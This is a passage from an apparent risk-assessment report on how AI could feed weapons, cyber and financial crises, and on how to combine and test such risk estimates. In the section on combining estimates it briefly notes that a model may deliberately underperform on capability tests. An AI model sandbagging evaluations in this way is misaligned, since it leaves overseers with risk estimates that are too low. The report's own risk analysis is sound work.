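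Progress in AI makes a fast change plausible. The Bank of England cites estimates from the research organisation METR that in 2020 AI could complete software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by 2025 it could complete tasks that take several hours. By mid-2026, the best models succeeded half the time at 16-hour tasks, and METR had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for task length from seven months to four. Cost has slowed adoption, but it becomes less of a constraint as capabilities spread to cheaper models. For example, *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* describes companies that capped their employees' spending on AI before looking for cheaper models.

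American employment figures do not yet show a sudden shock. Xinhua reports that unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025. The number of jobs also fell, by 6,000, after a gain of 144,000 in October. The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, so the reported loss is compatible with modest growth. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributed the fall in unemployment more to people leaving the workforce than to employers creating jobs. The unemployment rate is therefore not enough on its own, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

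National figures can also hide a shock to one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the wider American labour market that autumn. Both findings can be true if companies first stop hiring beginners and keep their existing staff. Both predate the strongest models of 2026, so an assessor should look for newer data on hiring by age and occupation.

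Governments may lose revenue even if automation leaves total output unchanged. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of national income and profits 40 percent, and the government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits. It collects 24 percent of national income. If AI moves five percentage points of national income from wages to profits, the government collects 23.25 percent. The economy would have to grow by about 3.2 percent to restore the lost revenue, and by more to cover any additional unemployment benefits.

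Public finances would also suffer if AI raised growth less than expected. The Bank of England notes that markets expect AI to raise growth and so help governments manage their debts. If investors abandoned that expectation, they might demand higher interest from the most indebted countries. An assessor should therefore test a government's budget against both rapid automation and weak growth, because either could strain it.

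### When economic damage becomes catastrophic

Lost output, lasting unemployment and the loss of essential services are better measures of an economic catastrophe than falling share prices. A stock market crash can erase trillions of dollars in market value without being a catastrophe, because a lower share price does not itself destroy factories or skills. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) defines an economic crisis as a fall of at least 10 percent in a country's output or consumption per person. A smaller fall can be catastrophic for a poor country or for people without savings, but assessors can use the threshold to compare scenarios.

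In the Bank of England's scenario, British output falls by less than a quarter of the 10 percent threshold, and a larger fall in share prices would not close the gap. A 45 percent fall in American shares reduces British output by 0.8 points, so if the effect is proportional, a fall to zero would reduce it by about 1.8 points. To reach 10 percent, credit would have to become far more expensive, or something outside the scenario would have to fail, such as the banks or the government bond market. An assessor who predicts a catastrophe should be able to name that additional failure and estimate its probability.

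There is a good case that the banking system would prevent such a failure. Banks have more capital than before 2008, the Bank of England's tests suggest that British banks could keep lending, and the ECB judges the euro area similarly. Many of the technology companies behind the data centres are also very profitable. The main weakness of this case is that banks do not always know their full exposure. The Bank of England warns that AI financing is varied and opaque, which can hide indirect exposures, and a stress test cannot include a loan that nobody has connected to AI.

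Cheap AI may also raise output by more than it costs investors. Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI a month at $10 each, and competition cuts the price to $2. Existing customers save $800. If the lower price raises sales by 300 units, worth an average of $6 each to the buyers, the buyers gain another $1,200 after paying for them. Developers' revenue falls only from $1,000 to $800, although they must also pay for the additional computing.

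Customers gain from cheap AI models, but their gains do not help the companies that borrowed to build data centres repay their lenders. A hospital may save money with a cheap model in the same month that an AI developer's default forces a fund to sell its bonds. If the lenders have enough capital, they can absorb the loss and the hospital keeps its savings, but otherwise they may stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI, and the economy could go into recession before the productivity gains arrive.

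## Mapping how one kind of crisis can set off another

A weapons, cyber or economic crisis can change the risk of the other two, so assessors need to examine these effects as well as estimate each risk separately.

In a cascade, one failure causes or worsens the next. For example, if a cyber attack stops a bank's payments, a company waiting for its money cannot pay its staff. A common cause is a single event or condition that raises several risks at once. An open-weight model that is good at both biology and hacking could help two kinds of attacker from the day of its release, even if neither attack leads to the other. A crisis can also make it harder to respond to a later one. A government that has borrowed heavily to rescue its banks may have less to spend on vaccines when a pandemic arrives.

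An assessor can distinguish a cascade from two crises that only share a cause by imagining that the first crisis was prevented. If they only share a cause, the second crisis happens anyway. In a cascade, the second crisis does not happen, or it still happens but does less harm because the first crisis did not weaken the response.

One situation can involve all three kinds of crisis. The Bank of England describes how the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026 pushed up energy prices and interest rates, while geopolitical tension also made cyber attacks more likely. A successful attack could add to the financial stress, and high public debt would limit what governments could do about it. Better bank security would help prevent such an attack, but it would not lower the price of oil.

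### Frameworks for interacting risks

A 2022 US law required an assessment of six global dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out for RAND in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They estimated that an asteroid large enough to devastate a country strikes about once every 100,000 years, but found little evidence or rigorous modelling for estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. They describe AI largely as an amplifier of other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and list interactions among hazards as one of four factors that drive changes in risk. If AI mainly amplifies other risks, an assessor who adds separate estimates for AI and pandemics may count an AI-assisted pandemic twice.

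*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) explains how a small shock can become a global catastrophe. It supplements the familiar ideas of hazard and vulnerability with amplification, in which damage grows far beyond the direct impact, and latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, a bank that abandons its paper procedures creates a latent risk that appears only when its computers fail. The framework helps assessors look for weaknesses that a list of hazards would omit. But the paper acknowledges that the framework can work poorly for hazards that trigger one another, and that talking about a global system can obscure which people and companies create the most risk.

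*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a United Nations report by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), used 254 survey responses from experts to find which of 302 catalogued hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. It selected the ten with the most agreement, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, infrastructure disruption and armed conflict. All 26 experts who gave an opinion on armed conflict thought it could escalate, while opinion on flash floods was split 38 to 39. No economic hazard made the top ten. The catalogue did not include AI, but respondents named it as a missing driver of other hazards. The survey is useful for choosing what to study first, but agreement among experts who have read the same research is not strong evidence that a hazard will escalate.

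A cross-impact matrix, a method that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, gives a number for how much one crisis raises the risk of another, which none of these frameworks does. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then its probability if one of the other events has happened, taking the others one at a time.

Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a major cyber attack on banks at 10 percent and of a financial crisis at 5 percent, and one expert estimates that a crisis would follow 60 percent of such attacks. These estimates are inconsistent, because attacks followed by a crisis would occur in 6 percent of years, more often than crises of every kind. The expert's estimate can be at most 50 percent. If the expert lowers it to 20 percent, an attack and a crisis occur together in 2 percent of years, so 40 percent of crisis years also have an attack. This overlap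 could arise because attacks cause crises, because crises make attacks more likely, or because something else causes both.

A causal loop diagram shows the direction of each effect. A plus sign means that two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign that they move in opposite directions:

```
withdrawals –(+)→ asset sales –(−)→ asset prices –(−)→ doubts about banks –(+)→ withdrawals
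```

A loop with an even number of minus signs, like this one, reinforces itself. An odd number makes it dampen the original change. The diagram does not show how strong the loop is, which determines whether it matters:

```
total withdrawals = first withdrawals ÷ (1 − further withdrawals caused by each £1 withdrawn)
```

If each £1 withdrawn causes another 50p of withdrawals, an initial £1 billion of withdrawals grows to £2 billion. At 90p it grows to £10 billion, and at £1 or more the run continues until something stops it. A central bank can weaken this feedback by lending to banks so that they do not have to sell assets.

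### The matrix

In the matrix below, a link is labelled "observed" if its mechanism has operated at least once, "modelled" if it rests on a quantitative model, and "conjectured" if it rests only on argument. Even an observed link may never have led to a catastrophe.

| First crisis | Raises weapons risk | Raises cyber risk | Raises economic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | retaliation or imitation | a disease outbreak leaves less capacity to cope with attacks (observed in a natural pandemic) | illness, closures and fear reduce output (observed; modelled on a large scale) |
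| Cyber | theft pays for weapons (observed); false alarms reach nuclear commanders, or stolen data helps a biological project (conjectured) | stolen passwords and leaked tools are reused | outages interrupt payments (observed); a wider crisis follows (partly modelled) |
| Economic | unpaid staff steal weapons material (observed) | budget cuts delay security updates (conjectured) | falling prices force more sales |

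**From weapons to economic crisis.** Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million. Evidence for larger economic effects comes from natural disease. According to Stauffer and colleagues, COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020. In a 2006 model by the economists Warwick McKibbin and Alexandra Sidorenko, an influenza pandemic that killed 142 million people cost $4.4 trillion, nearly a tenth of world output at the time. A deliberate attack could cost more than a natural outbreak with the same number of deaths if people feared another attack.

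**Weapons to cyber.** In March 2020 a cyber attack forced Brno University Hospital, which ran one of the Czech Republic's COVID-19 testing laboratories, to shut down its computers and postpone surgeries. The pandemic made the attack more harmful, but there is no good evidence that it caused the attack. An assessor should therefore raise the estimated harm from each cyber attack during an outbreak before raising the estimated number of attacks.

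The best-documented way that cyber attacks add to weapons risk is by funding weapons programmes. In 2024 a United Nations panel reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyber attacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies. The proceeds reportedly helped fund the country's weapons programmes. AI that makes such thefts easier could therefore support a nuclear programme without giving any nuclear advice.

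A cyber attack on nuclear command could do far more damage, but the evidence is much weaker. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the American military's warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked their radars and satellites and found no missiles. An intruder might create a similar false alarm or cut communications during a real crisis. Even an intruder who only meant to spy could cause alarm, because a state that found someone in its warning network might think an attack was about to begin.

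No publicly known cyber attack has produced a false nuclear warning. Separate sensors and isolated networks make this difficult, but ordinary office systems are easier to reach. In July 2025, attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into systems at the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, though officials knew of no stolen classified information. The spread of AI capabilities would make such break-ins more common, but more break-ins alone would not get attackers much closer to the command systems. An assessor should still include the link between cyber attacks and nuclear crises because the possible harm is so large, and should give its probability a wide range.

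Hackers have also stolen sensitive biological data, but the use of such data in a weapon is conjecture. In December 2020, hackers stole documents about a COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, and some were later leaked. Stolen data from dangerous research could restore knowledge to an open-weight model that its developer had filtered out of the training data. To carry out an attack, the thief would still need materials, laboratory skills and a means of delivery.

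An economic collapse can raise the risk of a weapons catastrophe. After the Soviet economy collapsed, many people who worked with nuclear material were paid poorly or not at all. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, hoping to sell it. The United States helped pay to improve security and to employ former weapons scientists in civilian work, which probably prevented other thefts. An ordinary recession is a much smaller shock, so an assessor should apply this link only to a collapse that stops a state from paying its guards and scientists.

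**Economic to cyber.** A bank or hospital that loses revenue may cut its security staff. Suppose the cut means it takes 20 days to install an update instead of 10. When attackers took a month to build an exploit, the organisation would have updated in time either way. If AI builds the exploit in two days, the cut leaves the organisation exposed for 18 days instead of 8. The spread of AI makes the same budget cut more dangerous, but there is little direct evidence of how often recessions lead to such cuts.

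### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

The link from cyber attacks to financial crises has the most detailed evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones hitting many institutions at once. Banks share operating systems, cloud companies and open-source code, so one flaw can expose all of them.

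| Step | Evidence | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find a flaw in software that many banks use | observed | the supplier finds and fixes it first |
| Several banks stop working together | observed after a faulty update, but not after an AI-assisted attack | different software, or backups that work without it |
| Other banks do not receive money they are owed | observed at one bank, modelled for many | central bank loans |
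| Lenders withdraw and banks sell assets | observed in 2008, but not after a cyber attack | enough cash and capital |
| Customers of healthy banks lose confidence | small deposit outflows observed | deposit insurance and fast, accurate information |

The Bank of England notes that by 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Some of the possible flaws will be false alarms, but the gap suggests how much checking and fixing remains. Defenders also have little time to react once an attacker is inside a network. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, 65 percent less than a year earlier.

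Both attackers and defenders can cause simultaneous outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report by the European Systemic Risk Board, cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies alone more than $5 billion.

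Faster patching raises this risk. Suppose a bank updates a critical system once a month and each update has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one outage a year is about 1.2 percent. If the bank switches to weekly updates and tests each one less, so that the risk per update doubles, the yearly chance rises to about 10 percent. If many banks install the same faulty update, they fail at the same time. The Bank of England expects more errors of this kind even in its most favourable scenario, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers.

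**Funding strain.** Banks pay one another throughout the day, and each relies partly on incoming payments to make its own. Suppose a bank starts the day with £2 billion in cash, has to pay out £10 billion and expects to receive £10 billion, of which £4 billion should come from a bank whose computers have failed. It is now £2 billion short. If another £4 billion of the expected money was due from a second bank whose computers also fail, the shortfall grows to £6 billion. The bank can normally borrow from other banks, but they may be waiting for payments from the same two banks.

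In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York able to receive and pay for government securities but unable to deliver them and collect the money. It had to borrow more than $20 billion from the Federal Reserve overnight. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee later used records of American payments to model cyber attacks on large banks. In their model, an attack that stopped any one of the five most active banks from sending payments affected 38 percent of the network on average. The disruption was much worse if other banks responded to the uncertainty by holding on to their cash.

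**Loss of confidence.** The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) lists payment disruption, shortages of cash and fire sales as possible effects of an attack on several institutions at once. A bank whose computers are down may still be solvent, but its customers cannot easily check. The Bank of England thinks confidence would suffer most if nobody could judge the size of an incident while it was happening. A bank can reopen and catch up on payments if it knows its records are correct, but it may have to stay closed to check them if it suspects attackers have altered account balances.

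In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, customers move deposits from small banks to larger ones after a series of attacks. That hurts the small banks, but the money stays in the banking system. In the most severe scenario, a state attacks payment systems, spreads false information and then, as part of the attack, leaks the AI model it used so that criminals will join in. The ESRB does not assign a probability to any of the scenarios.

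### How strong is the evidence for the whole path?

The path is plausible, but nobody has observed it from beginning to end. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) quotes the IMF's finding that cyber incidents had not yet been systemic. The same IMF research found modest deposit outflows at smaller American banks after attacks, but no major bank runs.

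Central payment systems have also failed without causing a crisis. Technical faults stopped Britain's CHAPS system for several hours in August 2023 and the euro area's TARGET services for most of a day in February 2025. Adrian and colleagues cite both as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Both are also evidence that markets can absorb a short outage when the cause is accidental and the records are intact. They are a poor guide to a week-long outage during which an attacker is still active.

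Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. In August, Andrew Bailey wrote to finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis. He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. According to FSB (2026), cyber risk is the most immediate concern about frontier AI, and borrowing by investors could amplify a fall in AI-related shares. Bailey also told firms to prepare for several companies or shared technologies to fail together, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

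These warnings are not fully independent. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England, whose July report uses much of the same language and cites the IMF's May article. The agreement between the warnings is good evidence of what senior officials worry about, but it should not count as several separate estimates of the risk.

Officials also disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, because banks must test changes and keep services running. The Bank of England thinks the outcome is still open and depends on how fast AI improves, how fast attackers get it and how fast firms adapt. Bailey (2026) noted in a July letter to Parliament that tests had not shown that AI could reliably attack well-defended targets. The autumn's events fit the Bank's more cautious view slightly better, since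 neither GLM-5.3's release nor PHP2Shell caused a banking crisis.

An invented example shows where the spread of AI capabilities matters most. Suppose several large banks fail together once every ten years on average. When they do, there is a 30 percent chance that other banks run short of cash. If that happens, there is a 20 percent chance that lenders withdraw, and if they withdraw, there is a 10 percent chance of a full crisis.

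| Conditions | Calculation | Crises from this path |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to AI, strong banks | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | one in about 1,700 years |
| Wide access triples the outages | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | one in about 560 years |
| Limited access, but banks already weak | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 | one in about 280 years |
| Wide access and weak banks | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 | one in about 93 years |

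Wide access triples the risk and weak banks raise it sixfold, so together they raise it eighteenfold. The two may also occur together, because a cheap and capable open-weight model could help attackers while reducing the profits that AI companies need to repay their lenders. An assessor who assumes healthy banks when testing the cyber attack, and working payment systems when testing the fall in AI shares, would miss the most dangerous case, in which both happen at once.

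Several measures could interrupt the path even if the attack succeeds. In his letter to Parliament, Bailey mentions rebuilding a bank's computers from scratch in an isolated environment and creating a stand-in service to provide the bank's most essential functions. Stauffer and colleagues use the term "circuit-breakers" for actions that slow or stop an escalating disaster. A stand-in service would be a particularly good circuit-breaker because it works whether the cause is an attack, a faulty update or a power cut.

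### Links that reduce risk

Some crises make others less likely. A fall in AI share prices could make it harder for leading companies to raise money, which would slow the development of dangerous capabilities and give defenders more time. This link is mostly conjecture, and the large technology companies increased their spending after Nvidia's record fall in January 2025.

A market fall could also speed up the spread of AI capabilities. Bankrupt companies might sell data centres cheaply, which would let smaller developers train models they could not afford before. If the leading companies cut their budgets more than their followers, the followers would also catch up sooner. An assessor should therefore estimate the effect on the best models separately from the effect on widely available ones.

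There is better evidence that a cyber attack can slow a weapons programme. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, so the benefit was temporary. Stuxnet also spread to computers outside Iran, which added to cyber risk.

The ESRB expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as it thinks earlier technologies did. An attack that frightens companies into fixing old systems can reduce the damage from the next one. But heavy security spending can make a bank less profitable, and so less able to absorb other losses.

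Connections between institutions can absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Suppose ten banks each have £1 billion to cover losses, and one of them loses £5 billion. On its own it fails, but if all ten share the loss equally, each loses £500 million and survives. If the loss is £12 billion, sharing it costs each bank £1.2 billion and all ten fail, whereas only one would fail without sharing. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe the same pattern in trade and other networks. An assessor therefore has to know the size of the shock before deciding whether a connection is helpful or dangerous.

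### Too many arrows

A common objection to such maps is that they make everything look connected, and this is true of maps that record only whether a link is possible. Three risks have six possible links between them, counting each direction separately, and twelve have 132. A clever analyst can invent a story for every one, and a map full of arrows doesn't show a decision-maker where to start.

One way to estimate an upper limit on how often one kind of crisis sets off another is to look at cases in which the first happened and the second did not. The 2008 financial crisis did not lead to an attack with a mass-casualty weapon, and the NotPetya cyberattack did not cause a banking crisis. If 30 major cyber incidents at financial institutions had caused no financial crisis, for instance, we could be about 95 percent confident that the chance of such an incident causing one was below 10 percent.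 The limit applies only to similar incidents, so we could infer little from it about an AI-assisted attack on many banks at once.

Another is to calculate how much each link adds:

```
added crises per year = yearly frequency of the first crisis × extra chance of the second
```

Suppose financial crises from all other causes occur once every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. If access to AI is limited and banks are strong, the path from cyber attacks in the earlier table adds 0.0006 a year, or about 1 percent, and an assessor could leave it out. If access is wide and banks are weak, it adds 0.0108, or about 22 percent, and leaving it out would be a serious mistake.

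An assessor should keep the link from cyber attacks to nuclear war, even though ranking links by frequency alone would remove it. If a nuclear war would do 10,000 times as much damage as a financial crisis, a link that adds one nuclear war every million years contributes as much expected harm as one that adds a financial crisis every century. But nobody has data that could distinguish one war in a million years from one in ten million, so the assessor should show this link separately from the total, which would otherwise depend mostly on a guess.

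## Combining the estimates and testing them

Besides separate estimates for weapons, cyber and economic catastrophes, a government needs to know how likely two of them are to happen in the same year, because it has only one budget and one set of emergency staff. An assessor can't calculate this from the separate estimates alone, however accurate they are.

In an illustrative example, each catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. If the three are independent, the chance that two or more happen in the same year is:

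```
exactly two: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
all three:   0.01³            = 0.000001
total:                          0.000298, or about 0.03 percent
```

Now suppose that one year in ten brings a common cause, such as the open release of a model that is very good at both biology and hacking. Each risk is 5.5 percent in those years and 0.5 percent in the others, so it still averages 1 percent (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5).

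```
bad years:   3 × 0.055² × 0.945 + 0.055³ = 0.00874
other years: 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ = 0.00007
average:     0.1 × 0.00874 + 0.9 × 0.00007 = 0.00094, or about 0.09 percent
```

A double catastrophe now happens about once every 1,100 years instead of once every 3,400. The correlation between any two of the risks is only about 0.02, which an analyst might round to zero.

Adding the three risks gives 3 percent, which is close to the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. That chance is 2.97 percent if the risks are independent and 2.90 percent with the common cause, which makes catastrophes more likely to happen in the same year. Expected losses can also be added, as long as two catastrophes together do no more damage than they would separately. If each costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $3 billion a year with or without the common cause. If a double catastrophe costs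 an extra $300 billion because the response is overwhelmed, the common cause raises the expected loss by only about $0.2 billion a year. Dependence matters much more to a government or insurer that could survive one catastrophe but not two.

A shared cause has its largest effect on the worst outcomes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an example in which each AI system causes 0.15 units of harm on average through its own mistakes, and a shared failure adds 1 unit per system with a probability of 3 percent. The average harm per system is 0.18 units, but it rises to 0.75 in the worst 5 percent of cases, because three in five of those cases include the shared failure. Adding more systems hardly lowers the 0.75, as with banks that share a model.

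### When nobody can name the common cause

If an assessor knows the common cause, it is best to include it in the model, as in the example. Otherwise, a copula can join the separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends copulas for AI risks because an assessor can fit each risk to its own data and then choose how strongly to link the risks.

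The type of copula matters most for extreme events. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one risk has its worst year in 100, the other does too about 13 percent of the time. For the worst year in 1,000, the figure is only about 5 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as events become more extreme. A normal copula can therefore make the worst catastrophes look almost unrelated. Other types, such as the t-copula, keep extreme events linked.

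Even economists, who have far more data, have made less progress on joint risks than on separate ones, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026). That paper uses a normal copula as a second-best solution. There are no loss records for AI catastrophes from which to estimate how extreme losses are linked, so *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests using data on cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents instead. These data are reasonable substitutes for cyber and some financial losses, but they are almost no help in estimating how a cyber attack and an epidemic might coincide. For that pair, the assessor should test several assumed strengths of dependence.

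The estimates can also share an error. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests may underrate a model because the testers did not draw out its full ability or because the model deliberately underperformed. Every estimate that relies on those tests would then be too low.

### Asking experts and pooling their answers

Most of the inputs come from experts, because the events are too rare to estimate from past cases. Experts tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. To counter this, SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to collect the ranges for its cyber estimates. Murray and colleagues also gave the experts practice questions and had skilled forecasters challenge their reasoning. One risk model could take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

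The rule the organisers use to pool the answers can change the result several-fold. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 10 percent. The median is 0.5 percent, the geometric mean is 0.7 percent and the ordinary average is 2.6 percent. The median prevents one extreme answer from dominating, but the average is better if the expert who said 10 percent may know something the others do not. The organisers should choose the rule before seeing the answers, and should also publish the individual estimates.

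Pooling each input separately can also hide links between inputs. For example, an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the inputs for each simulation run from one randomly chosen expert.

The choice of panel matters too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts about AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments) generally gave lower probabilities of a biological catastrophe than specialists did, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

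Even a carefully collected answer can be misread. One survey asked AI experts what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The organisers first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

### How good the forecasts have been

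The 2022 tournament gives the most useful record, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that its 169 participants had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
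| Score on understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Both also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

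An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

Forecasts of harm have a much shorter record than forecasts of capability. In the clearest case, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. An assessor should therefore expect capabilities somewhat sooner than forecast but estimate separately how much they help an attacker, because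 people who underestimated AI's test scores do not necessarily underestimate the damage it will do.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose view of rare catastrophes to trust.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds and shows them one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) used three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

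For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

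| Risk | Experts | Catastrophe if practices continue | Catastrophe with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | | 11% |

(The published text gives no figure for inequality and unemployment if practices continue.)

A 21 percent chance over five years is about 4.6 percent a year if the risk is constant. The category covers everything from malware to pathogens and autonomous weapons, so the 21 percent figure is not an estimate for any one of the paths in the earlier sections. No category covers a financial crash, although the experts rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

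The financial threshold can also be read in different ways. One expert wrote that cyber attacks already exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. This expert was apparently adding up ordinary losses, which gives a much higher probability than counting only a single enormous attack, as others may have done. The scale also has no level for a single loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range that includes several cyber attacks that insurers have modelled.

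Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that risk specialists may give higher probabilities than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried. The experts also answered before the cyber advances of 2026. The results are therefore good evidence that specialists consider weapons and cyber attacks one of the largest AI risks, but weak evidence that the true probability is near 21 percent.

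The results also show why the probabilities can't simply be added. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and these chances add up to at least 180 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all came from the same events, that chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities and expect the outcomes to be correlated, so their data cannot narrow this range.

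Much of the overlap between categories is double counting. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyber attacks" and "dangerous capabilities". An assessor can avoid this by counting each event only under the category of whatever started it. A banking crisis set off by a cyber attack then counts only under cyber attacks, and the economic estimate covers only crises with other causes.

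Analysts can also count uplift twice. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities. The 1.5 percent already includes AI's help, so multiplying it by an uplift factor would count that help again.

### Heavy-tailed losses

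In some kinds of disaster, such as road accidents, no single event does much to change the yearly total. Losses are heavy-tailed if a few enormous events can outweigh all the others. In the invented example below, an event with ten times the loss is only five times as rare:

| Loss per event | Average frequency | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | every year | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | every 5 years | $2 billion |
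| $100 billion | every 25 years | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | every 125 years | $8 billion |

The largest events account for more than half of the expected loss, but there is an 85 percent chance that a 20-year record contains none of them, so an average from such a record would probably be far too low. The total also depends on the largest event included in the table. Adding a $10 trillion event that occurs once every 625 years would more than double the total, and no record is long enough to show whether it should be included.

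Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, because their experts give a range for the average rather than for the worst cases. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. One way is to fit a curve to only the largest known losses and extend it. This works if the largest events are bigger versions of ordinary ones, but a worm that spreads by itself behaves differently from a break-in at one company. For such cases, a detailed scenario like those insurers use is a better guide than a curve. Either way, the assessor should state the largest loss included and show how including a larger one would change the total.

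### Finding the assumptions that matter

Sensitivity analysis tests how much the result depends on each assumption. The simplest version changes one input from its lowest to its highest plausible value and keeps the others fixed. In SaferAI's ransomware estimate, the number of groups varied 40-fold and the number of attempts about sevenfold, so better evidence about the number of groups would narrow the result much more than better evidence about attempts.

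Dependence deserves the same test. In each row below, a bad year comes once in ten years and each of the three risks still averages 1 percent:

| Each risk in bad years | Each risk in other years | Chance of two or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.23% |

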